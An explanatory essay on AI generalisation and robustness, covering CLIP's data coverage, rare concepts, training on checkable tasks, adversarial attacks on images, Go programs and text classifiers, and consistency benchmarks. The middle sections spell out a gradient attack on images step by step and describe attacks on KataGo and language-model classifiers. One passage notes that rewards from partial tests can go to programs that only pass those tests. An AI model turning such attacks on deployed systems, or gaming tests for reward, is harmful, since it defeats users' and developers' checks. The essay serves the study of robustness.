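In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. It classified ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's examples and scored 76.2%, the same as ResNet-101, an older network trained on those examples. On sketches of the same kinds of object, ResNet-101 scored 25.2% and CLIP scored 60.2%.

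CLIP differed from earlier models in the amount of training data, the source of that data, the use of captions instead of labels, and the training objective, which rewards matching each picture to its own caption. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested these factors separately. The researchers paired several hundred thousand ImageNet photographs with their owners' original captions and trained models on these pairs using CLIP's objective. The captions and the objective added almost no robustness. Switching to pictures from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, changed robustness substantially, with or without captions. The researchers also ruled out the size of the training set as the cause.

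This result strongly supports the coverage explanation. It also counts against a cruder account of scaling, since adding more pictures of the same mix did not have the same effect. It does not show what the varied data supplied. The web contains many sketches, so CLIP may simply have trained on pictures almost identical to the test images.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) found that near-copies of test images in the training data explain little of CLIP's success. For each test image, the researchers measured its similarity to the closest ImageNet training image. They then removed every image in a public web dataset that was more similar to the test image than that, and trained CLIP from scratch on the rest. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, far above that of ImageNet models with comparable scores on ordinary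 photographs.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed whole styles from the training data, so that one model trained only on natural photographs and never on drawings, paintings or other renditions. A significant part of the performance on the missing style disappeared. Together the two experiments show that coverage matters for these models at the level of whole styles. CLIP needed sketches in its training data to do well on the test sketches, but not a close match for each one.

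### Rare concepts and improbable answers

In Hutter's model, one example is enough to learn a case permanently, but real models need many more. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counted how often thousands of concepts, such as particular animals or aircraft, appeared in the pictures and captions of public training sets. It compared these counts with models' accuracy on 17 classification tests and two retrieval tests, and with the quality of pictures that other models generated.

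Accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 improved accuracy about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The pattern persisted when the team controlled for how similar the training and test images were. This is still a correlation, and common concepts may be easier for other reasons, but the deletion experiments make a causal explanation more plausible. A concept that appears a thousandth as often as another is three tenfold increases behind it, and enlarging the whole dataset does not close that gap because it multiplies both counts by the same factor.

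Language models show a related effect even when the task stays the same. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is probable text, even if probability has no bearing on the task. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages that all used the same simple cipher. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

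*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) relates this result to Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an answer given a prompt is proportional to

P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

The second factor can change the answer only when decoding is uncertain, because perfect decoding makes the first factor zero for every wrong answer. Suppose the letters favour the right sentence over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong one is 100 times more common in ordinary text. The combined odds are then 10 to 1 for the wrong sentence. A similar bias towards familiar answers may contribute to guessing at rare facts.

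In 2024, members of the group ran similar tests on OpenAI's o1, a newer model than GPT-4 that reasons at length before answering. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, but was still less accurate when the right answer was improbable. Scaling had made the skill more exact, which reduced the influence of the second factor but did not remove it.

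### Practice on verifiable tasks

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks offers a way to keep expanding coverage after the supply of existing human writing and photographs runs out. These are tasks whose results a program can check quickly, such as a calculation with a known answer, code that must pass tests, or a formal proof.

Developers collect or generate problems, the model makes many attempts at each, and the checker picks out the successes. These successes are in effect new training examples that no human wrote.

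Training on a model's own successes can begin from a very low success rate. If each attempt has a chance q of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give more than 99%. Training on these successes raises q, and the model can then start on problems that were previously out of reach. If q is zero, there are no successes to train on, so developers need problems of graded difficulty.

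Generated problems can also fill gaps in human text, because a program can produce any number of sums, of any length, with correct answers. But training on many generated problems does not guarantee reliability. Saxton and colleagues' network failed to add seven ones, although it had trained on generated sums of up to ten numbers.

This new coverage extends only to what the checker checks. A proof checker such as Lean inspects every step, so a proof that passes is correct throughout. Tests of a program usually try only some of its possible inputs, so a program that passes them but fails on others earns the same reward as a correct one. Training then raises the test score but may leave the untested inputs as thinly covered as before.

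### Work that is slow or hard to check

Mathematics and programming suit this method unusually well because answers can often be checked quickly and definitively. If a check takes one second, a thousand machines can mark a million attempts in about 17 minutes. Learning whether a research direction was worth choosing may take six months, and more machines won't shorten that round of practice. If the coverage explanation is right, models should be weaker where feedback is slow or unclear.

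METR's evaluations in 2026 mostly agree with this prediction. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In a summary published in November, METR (2026) judged the later Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

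Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's wider update. The new set of tasks included much longer ones and more that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, the length of the software tasks that models could complete kept growing exponentially.

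Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended work. They had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. These are first results from a project that will repeat the test with newer models. They are better evidence that a gap exists now than that it is growing, because showing a trend requires comparable scores from several dates.

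METR's ratings suggest that open-ended work is also improving. Newsroom America reports that models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on test design in about a year. It is unclear how a design can be even narrowly above the bar when METR's staff found none useful. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, no doubt partly because the tasks are hard to score for the same reason they are hard to practise on.

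The gap could also have causes other than missing practice. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, but METR's tasks were both easier and more verifiable. Open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and to depend on unstated preferences. A cleaner test would match tasks for length and difficulty and vary only the speed and clarity of the feedback. Until someone runs that test, the gap is consistent with the coverage explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

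### Proofs that no training set contained

Hutter's learner only stores answers it has seen, so it could never prove a new theorem. Models have helped to find new results that were not in their training data, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If coverage means having stored the answer, it cannot explain these results.

Defenders of the explanation reply that training covers skills rather than answers. A new proof combines familiar kinds of steps, such as bounding a sum or reducing one problem to another. A model that has practised each kind of step many times can try combinations that nobody has written down.

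*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) shows how this could work in a setting simple enough to analyze mathematically. It extends Hutter's approach to data generated by layers of rules. Each symbol expands into a short string of symbols by one of m rules, and those symbols expand in the same way, for L layers in total. A network can learn a rule once there are enough examples to distinguish the rule's statistical effects from chance. If all the rules are equally common and there are v symbols, the number of examples required grows as v × m^L.

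With ten symbols, five alternative expansions for each, and three layers in which every symbol expands into two, the formula gives 1,250 training examples, times a constant. The same rules can generate 781,250 different inputs. A learner that acquires the rules can therefore handle many inputs that were not in its training set, whereas one that stores answers would need to train on nearly all the possible inputs.

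The learning curve in this case is S-shaped, with accuracy staying low for a long time and then climbing quickly as the rules become detectable. The history of the MATH benchmark looks more like this curve than like a smooth power law, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same. If some rules are much rarer than others, a long tail reappears among the skills themselves, because the rare rules become detectable only with far more data.

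*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument, suggesting that a model that has memorized rare examples can use them in new combinations. A mathematician who remembers an obscure lemma can similarly use it in a new proof.

The new proofs refute the explanation that the training data covered the answers, but not the explanation that it covered the skills. The two are not fully separable in real models, however. GPT-4 evidently could decode the cipher, since it decoded half of the likely sentences, yet it usually failed when the correct answer was an unlikely sentence. A model trained on the parts of a task can succeed on a new combination of them, but not dependably.

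### Altered pictures of familiar things

Adversarial examples are harder to explain by sparse coverage. ImageNet has over a thousand photographs for a typical category, yet an attacker can invisibly change a picture from one of these categories and make the network misclassify it. If coverage is measured by categories such as "school bus", it was dense, and the network should not fail on these pictures.

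Networks may misclassify altered pictures because ordinary training sets contain no photographs with a carefully calculated pattern added. Mądry and colleagues did make networks more resistant by training them on such pictures. But novelty alone is not enough to explain the errors, because every new photograph also differs from all the training photographs, usually by far more than the attacker's change, and networks classify most new photographs correctly. To explain the errors by coverage, one would also have to show why a small calculated change takes a picture outside the covered region when a large natural one does not.

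Hutter's formula partly explains this. An altered picture has a probability θ_k close to zero in ordinary use, so errors on it add almost nothing to the average. Training to reduce the average therefore does little to remove them. The formula does not predict that changes too small to see will cause failures on so many ordinary photographs. That depends on how networks divide up the space of possible images, which we cannot learn by counting training examples.

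### Measuring coverage beforehand

Both replies rely on redefining the kinds of case after seeing the result. If a model proves a theorem, its defender can say that the training data covered the necessary skills, and if it misreads an altered picture, the defender can say that the data did not cover pictures of that sort. Calling every success covered and every failure uncovered explains nothing, because no result could contradict it.

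Testing whether coverage explains a model's errors requires three things to be fixed before the model is tested: a list of the kinds of case, a measure of how well the training data sample each one, and a prediction of how accuracy will vary with that measure. The study that counted how often concepts appear in image collections comes close to this standard. So does the cipher experiment, because McCoy and colleagues predicted the effect of probability from the training task and could sort the answers into likely and unlikely ones without looking at GPT-4's score. Retraining a model on altered data is a better test, because it changes coverage directly and can show that the change has no effect. When researchers removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data, its accuracy changed very little, which ruled out the version of the explanation that attributed CLIP's accuracy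 mainly to those images.

No comparable measurement supports the claim about mathematical skills. Such a measurement would require listing proof techniques, counting how often each appears in the training data and in the reinforcement learning, and predicting which theorems a model could prove. Outsiders cannot count them because the leading developers do not publish their training data. Even with the data, the list might be hard to write. Feldman remarks that his subpopulations need not match any category people would recognize, because they depend on the representation the network has formed.

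In 2019 that representation did not yet exist for the models that would later matter. For each limit, a forecaster could still have asked the rougher questions of whether people already published many examples of the cases that models failed, and whether a program could check attempts at them.

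## Inputs chosen by an adversary

An invisible change to a picture of a school bus can make a network misread it. Counting training examples does not explain this error. Another explanation is that an adversary chose the input. Scaling lowers the error rate on inputs drawn at random, but some errors remain, and an adaptive attack, which searches for failures in one particular model, can find them even if they are rare in ordinary use.

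If this is right, ordinary scaling should help little against an adaptive attack. It should help much more on a fixed set of hard questions, even if the set was built from an earlier model's mistakes, because nobody has searched for the newer model's mistakes. Experiments on photographs, the board game Go and text classifiers test both predictions.

### How to attack a photograph

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the standard test, an attacker may change each number by at most 8, a limit researchers write as 8/255.

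Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual attack. It requires the network's weights and resembles training in reverse. Instead of changing the weights to reduce the loss, the attacker changes the picture to increase it:

1. Shift every number by a random amount within the limit.
2. Calculate, for each number, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss on the correct label.
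3. Move each number by 2 in that direction.
4. If a number now differs from the original by more than 8, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The team used ten rounds in training and 40 in testing.

If δ is the change so far, α the step size and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, each round computes

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L))

Small changes can have large effects because they add up, as Ian Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out in 2014. Suppose a network's score for "horse" were a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, and all the weights had the same size w but different signs. Raising or lowering each number by 8 at random would shift the score by about 8w × √3,072, or 440w, because most of the changes would cancel out. An attacker who matched each change to the sign of its weight would shift the score by 8w × 3,072, or about 24,600w, 55 times as much.

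Real networks behave roughly like weighted sums when their inputs change very slightly. This fills a gap in the coverage explanation by showing why the much larger natural differences between photographs cause few errors, which is that nobody has lined them up with the network's weights.

### Training against the attack

The standard defence, adversarial training, runs the attack during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as

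min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, f_θ(x + δ) is the network's output for the altered picture, y is the correct label, L is the loss and S is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. At each step, the program attacks a batch of pictures using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. It needs new attacks at every step because the old ones were made for weights that have since changed. With a ten-round attack, each step takes about nine times as much computation as in ordinary training.

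Robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that a network still classifies correctly after an attack within the stated limit. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with a standard set of four attacks and lowers a network's score if someone finds a better attack. The table shows an ordinary network, the 2018 method of Mądry and colleagues, and later entries that raised the record.

| Network | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Robust accuracy |
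|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues was still at the top in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. Progress has slowed, with robust accuracy rising by 22 points between 2018 and 2020 but by only eight in the next four years.

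Even these scores are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. One 2024 entry reached 75.28% against the standard attacks, which would be a record, but an attack adapted to its unusual component lowered its score to 73.10%. Four published defences near the bottom of the leaderboard retain less than 2% accuracy.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The robust networks averaged 87.5% accuracy on these photographs, and the best ordinary network scored 99.5%. Some of this 12-point gap is due to the better designs of the best ordinary networks. The average gap between robust networks and ordinary ones of the same or a similar design was 7.6 points. A developer who mainly wants a low average error therefore has a reason to avoid adversarial training,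 the one method known to reduce adversarial error substantially.

### A scaling law for robustness

The record could be low simply because nobody has spent enough on adversarial training. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial photographs, which they made with image generators of varying quality. For perfect artificial photographs, their formula for the loss reduces to

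L(N, D) = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain even if both were infinite.

The formula indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images using no more computation, then beat it by about one point of robust accuracy. The team's largest network set the current record.

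The long-term prediction is much less encouraging, with robust accuracy rising slowly and leveling off near 90%. Matching people on the same attacked images would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images. That is roughly a billion times what the record network used, and would occupy 25,000 leading AI chips for about 3,000 years.

This estimate assumes that the method stays the same. It could prove wrong, as the 2021 extrapolation for the MATH benchmark did, and the team calls for better algorithms and designs. But two years later, no new method had beaten the team's record.

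To find out why the curve levels off, the team looked at the 2,629 test photographs, out of 10,000, that the record network misclassified after the attack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions. The people averaged about 64% accuracy and GPT-4 got 44%. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 photographs correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to where the scaling curve flattens.

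People failed partly because the attack had changed what the pictures showed. One altered picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse. The team counted 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid, meaning that at most one of the four classifiers named the original class and no person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

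| | All attacked photographs | Without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.8 points | 17.0 points |

Removing the invalid photographs leaves the network 21 points short of a perfect score, down from 26. People's score rises by about as much, so the gap between the network and people stays about the same. Faulty test images therefore explain the plateau better than they explain the present gap.

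The comparison also favours people, because they saw inputs that the attack had found by searching for the network's mistakes, and nobody had searched for people's mistakes. The study was also small, and its three participants all belonged to the research team.

### Data, size and fragile features

Theorists have given several reasons why ordinary training leaves networks so exposed. One is a shortage of examples, which *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses using two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in d dimensions. With a suitable amount of scatter, one example is enough to learn a rule with low average error. For a rule that also withstands small changes to every coordinate, the number of examples needed grows roughly as √d. The rule learned from one example has many slightly wrong weights, whose effects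 mostly cancel out on random inputs, but an attacker can exploit them all at once.

RobustBench entries from a single 2020 paper support this. A large network trained with extra images reached 65.87% robust accuracy, while one of the same design trained without them reached 57.14%. A much smaller network trained with extra images reached 62.76%. Here, the extra data raised accuracy by nearly nine points and the larger network raised it by about three.

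*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows why size should matter as well. A network is smooth if a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. The paper proves, under fairly general conditions, that if a network with p parameters closely fits n noisily labelled examples, each made up of d numbers, its steepest slope is at least about √(nd/p). Smoothness therefore requires about nd parameters, whereas about n can be enough to fit the examples.

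For the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million. The record network has more than twice that many parameters, yet it fails on a quarter of attacked photographs. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets a minimum size for a smooth network but doesn't guarantee that a network of that size will be smooth. The network also trained on hundreds of millions of artificial photographs, which raises nd to about a trillion. The true minimum is probably much lower, because real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

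*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right class. The team altered each training photograph until an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then gave it that wrong label. To a person, the whole dataset looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on this dataset still classified unaltered test photographs far better than chance, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

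According to this theory, better average performance brings no protection because ordinary training reinforces any pattern that lowers average error, even one an attacker can easily disturb. The theory also explains why robust networks do worse on unaltered photographs, since they have to give up some useful patterns. It fits the invalid photographs too, because an attacker who can no longer exploit invisible patterns has to change visible ones.

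Robust networks still don't classify images the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for artificial images on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two answers was right. Seventeen other robust networks, which played no part in making the images, agreed with people 67% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The four networks used to make the images each matched people's choices about half the time, but this is weaker evidence, because one network in each pair had to agree with the person and the other had to disagree, so the average could only be about 50%.

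None of these theories explains everything. In Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law for adversarial training, model size and data each reduce the loss separately, and with good artificial images it is most efficient to increase both at about the same rate. None of the theories gives a reason to expect much robustness from scaling ordinary training alone.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go largely avoids three objections to the results of adaptive attacks on photographs. With photographs, the altered pictures may be invalid inputs, the networks may not be good enough yet, and there may not be enough training data. In Go, every legal move is a valid input, the best programs are far stronger than any person, and they can generate as many training games as needed by playing against themselves.

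Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program in games against a frozen copy of it. The attacker could get the KataGo network's evaluation of any position but had no access to its weights. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

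The attacker loses to amateur Go players. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to protect from capture. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs. More computation during play did not solve the problem. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo carried out ten million steps of look-ahead search per move.

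Once people understood the trick, it looked easy to fix, since a novice can learn to defend against it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions containing such rings to the program's training games.
- The researchers put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo then trained against it.
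- They trained a new program using a transformer, in case the fault lay in the kind of network that most Go programs use.

| Defence | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to new attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions (December 2023 version) | None | 65% with 4,096 search steps per move |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% with 512 steps, 42% with 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 2.5% with 512 steps | 78% with 65,536 |

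The two figures for new attackers in the middle row come from different programs. One program used less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended version of KataGo, and the other used 26%.

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A person would find the differences slight and the defence no harder, but KataGo did not carry over what it had learned from one variation to the next. Training on more examples protected it against those examples but much less against others of the same kind. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only against opponents like itself does little to make a program explore such positions.

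The defences had some effect. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same experiments, reports that the attacker's win rate against the version with added positions fell from 65% at 4,096 steps to 27% at 65,536. More computation during play therefore helped more once training had dealt with the simplest form of the attack. But a later version of KataGo, from May 2024, lost 56% of games to another new attacker while using 65,536 steps.

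### Text classifiers

Go programs and image classifiers are specialized systems, and larger general-purpose models might be less fragile. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models from about 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. The attacks searched for a short string of text that would make the classifier wrong when added to an input.

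Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference. Nearly all the models did well on these three tasks before the attack, so accuracy on ordinary inputs was a poor guide to robustness.

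Adversarial training worked well at every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models reached the same robustness with fewer examples, but they needed more computation because each example took more to process. They also better resisted an attack that differed slightly from the one in training. Training attacks put the adversarial string at the very end of the input. Large models kept most of their protection when the string was only near the end, but no model reliably kept it when the string came at the beginning.

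The researchers then compared how much computation attack and defense require. For a model of any given size, if attacker and defender both double their computation, the attacker's success rate rises. This advantage shrinks as models grow, and if the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more computation than defending it.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the published data from these experiments using a method registered in advance. On the spam task, the computation needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). Doubling a model's size thus increased the computation needed to defend it by about half. It doubled the computation used for the original training, since all the models trained on the same amount of text. As a share of that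 training computation, defence therefore fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to about 0.03% for the largest.

This counts against the idea that larger models become ever harder to protect, but only for an attack of fixed strength and of the type the model trained against. When the defender trained against a weaker attack, no model reached the 10% target. Canale also warns that the smaller models went through more rounds of training, which may have made the exponent look lower than it is. For the four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimate is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive.

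Howe and colleagues noted in 2025 that even the leading chat models were still vulnerable despite their developers' efforts. As of late 2026, attackers who adapt to a model still succeed.

### Hard questions that stay the same

Scaling has worked much better on tests that people built from models' mistakes and then left unchanged. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of unaltered photographs that the network ResNet-50 had misclassified. The larger ResNet-101 scored 2.7% on it and CLIP scored 77.1%, although the two were equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

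Tests of language models show the same pattern. WinoGrande and Humanity's Last Exam selected questions that were hard for particular models, but stronger models score highly on both.

Part of the improvement on such tests comes from how people build them. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On a test made up only of the first model's errors, the first model scores zero and the second scores 90%, although neither is better. Real models share many errors, as ResNet-101's score shows, so this effect cannot explain most of CLIP's gain. But a model's high score on another model's errors is weak evidence of how many of its own errors a new search would find.

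Scale also helps image classifiers handle altered pictures if nobody tailors the alterations to the model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 classifiers on noise, patterned masks, style changes and other alterations, none aimed at a particular model. They measured each model's failure rate, the share of pictures it classified correctly before the alteration but incorrectly afterward. This rate fell by about three percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by about 13 for every tenfold increase in parameters. The two figures overlap, since models with more training data also tended to be larger. The best model's failure rate was 10%.

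Adversarial NLI, a 2019 test of whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, falls between a fixed test and an adaptive attack. People wrote questions to fool a particular model, the researchers trained a stronger model partly on those questions, and the writers tried again, for three rounds. Later language models scored higher on the questions from every round. But the writers had still fooled each new model, even though it had trained on the questions that fooled the previous one.

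## Consistency when no one is attacking

Adversarial NLI used questions written to make models fail, but most users aren't trying to do that. They ask ordinary questions, sometimes twice or in different words, and want the right answer every time. Consistency means succeeding on every repeated run and every harmless rewording of a task, with no attacker present.

If worst-case errors persist despite scaling only because attackers search for them, models should become steadily more consistent in ordinary use, where nobody is searching for them. If consistency has stalled there too, the adversarial explanation is too narrow. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows consistency improving more slowly than average accuracy, and some measures barely moved.

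### Easy questions asked repeatedly

In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing or punctuation, moved the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. Larger models were sensitive to formatting too.

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2026, measures consistency on questions that most people can answer. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs without steam at the front of a picture. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 questions form 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

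The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every repeat and variation in a family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. Failures evidently cluster in certain families, since a model that answered each of four questions four times, with an independent 3% chance of error each time, would get only 61% of families completely right.

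The improvement in consistency is clearer when weaker models are included. Kelly and colleagues plotted 12 of their 18 models, including small, fast ones. When one success in four attempts was enough, all 12 scored between 98.5% and 100%. When all four attempts had to succeed, they scored between 18.6% and 92.4%. Nearly all the difference between good and poor models on this exam is therefore in consistency. The models also differ in design and training, so this is not a clean test of scaling, but the results are hard to explain if consistency has not improved.

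The scores understate how reliable models are on everyday questions, because the team selected questions that models had already answered wrongly. It gave each candidate question four times to each of five models from the first half of 2026, and kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If every answer to a question has the same chance of being wrong, a question with an error rate of 10% would pass this filter 88% of the time, one with a rate of 1% would pass 18% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would pass only 2% of the time. The exam therefore contains a much higher proportion of error-prone questions than ordinary use does. Reviewers also required that a failure look absurd, and the team based its categories partly on embarrassing errors that people had shared on social media.

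The filter also affects the gap between the two scores. Since one wrong answer in 20 was enough to include a question, the exam has many questions that models usually get right but sometimes miss, and these are the ones that lower the strict score. As on other tests built from earlier models' mistakes, newer models have an advantage over the five on the panel. The exam compares these newer models with each other fairly, but it doesn't measure how often any of them fails in daily use.

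Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols, probably because a model that misreads a sign then reasons about the wrong letters. The best models are more consistent on text alone than they are overall.

### Twelve measures of reliability

In 2024 New York City launched a chatbot to advise businesses. Ten journalists asked it the same question and got different, incorrect answers. Rabanser and colleagues give this as an example of what accuracy scores miss. They tested 14 models as agents on two benchmarks: GAIA, a set of open-ended, multi-step problems, and the airline customer-service tasks in *τ-bench*. They introduced faults and rewordings that imitated ordinary variation, not attacks.

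Their twelve measures fall into four groups borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The results come from *Key Findings*, the Princeton University team's summary.

| Group | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow the same steps and cost about the same | Little progress |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Near the maximum for faults and formats; rewording still hurts some models much more than others |
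| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence is a guide to its success | Better calibration; mixed results at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm follows | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only modestly. The pattern was the same when the team's public summary extended the period to 24 months. Reliability rose moderately on structured tasks and hardly at all on open-ended ones.

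The split result on predictability matters to anyone who uses an agent's confidence to decide which work to check. An agent is calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks where it states 70% confidence. But if an agent states 70% on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks will fail. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination moved in different directions on the two benchmarks and in some cases got worse.

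Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The team's explanation is that a larger model knows more ways to solve a task, so its runs differ more. The definition of consistency suggests another reason. For outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues use the average over tasks of

1 − s² / (p(1 − p))

where p is the share of runs that succeeded on a task and s² is the variance of the results. Since a run either succeeds or fails, s² equals p(1 − p) whenever the results are mixed, apart from a correction for the small number of runs. When all the runs agree, s² is zero. A task therefore scores about 0 if even one run differs from the others, and 1 if they all agree, including when they all fail.

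Suppose a small model always solves 10% of tasks, always fails 80% and varies on the other 10%. Its consistency is about 0.9. A larger model that always solves 60%, always fails 20% and varies on 20% scores only about 0.8, although it dependably solves six times as many tasks. Consistency can therefore stay flat while the amount of work an agent can be trusted to do increases greatly, though separating reliability from accuracy still makes sense for diagnosis.

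The measure of sensitivity to rewording has the opposite weakness, because it can understate the true sensitivity. It divides accuracy on reworded instructions by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, the ratio is still 1. Even so, models differed substantially on this measure, and many were affected less by a tool that stopped working than by a paraphrase.

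Faulty tests account for some of the apparent unreliability. When the team removed tasks with grading errors, safety and predictability scores rose almost everywhere. The paper, from February 2026, also predates the models that did best on Humanity's First Exam.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

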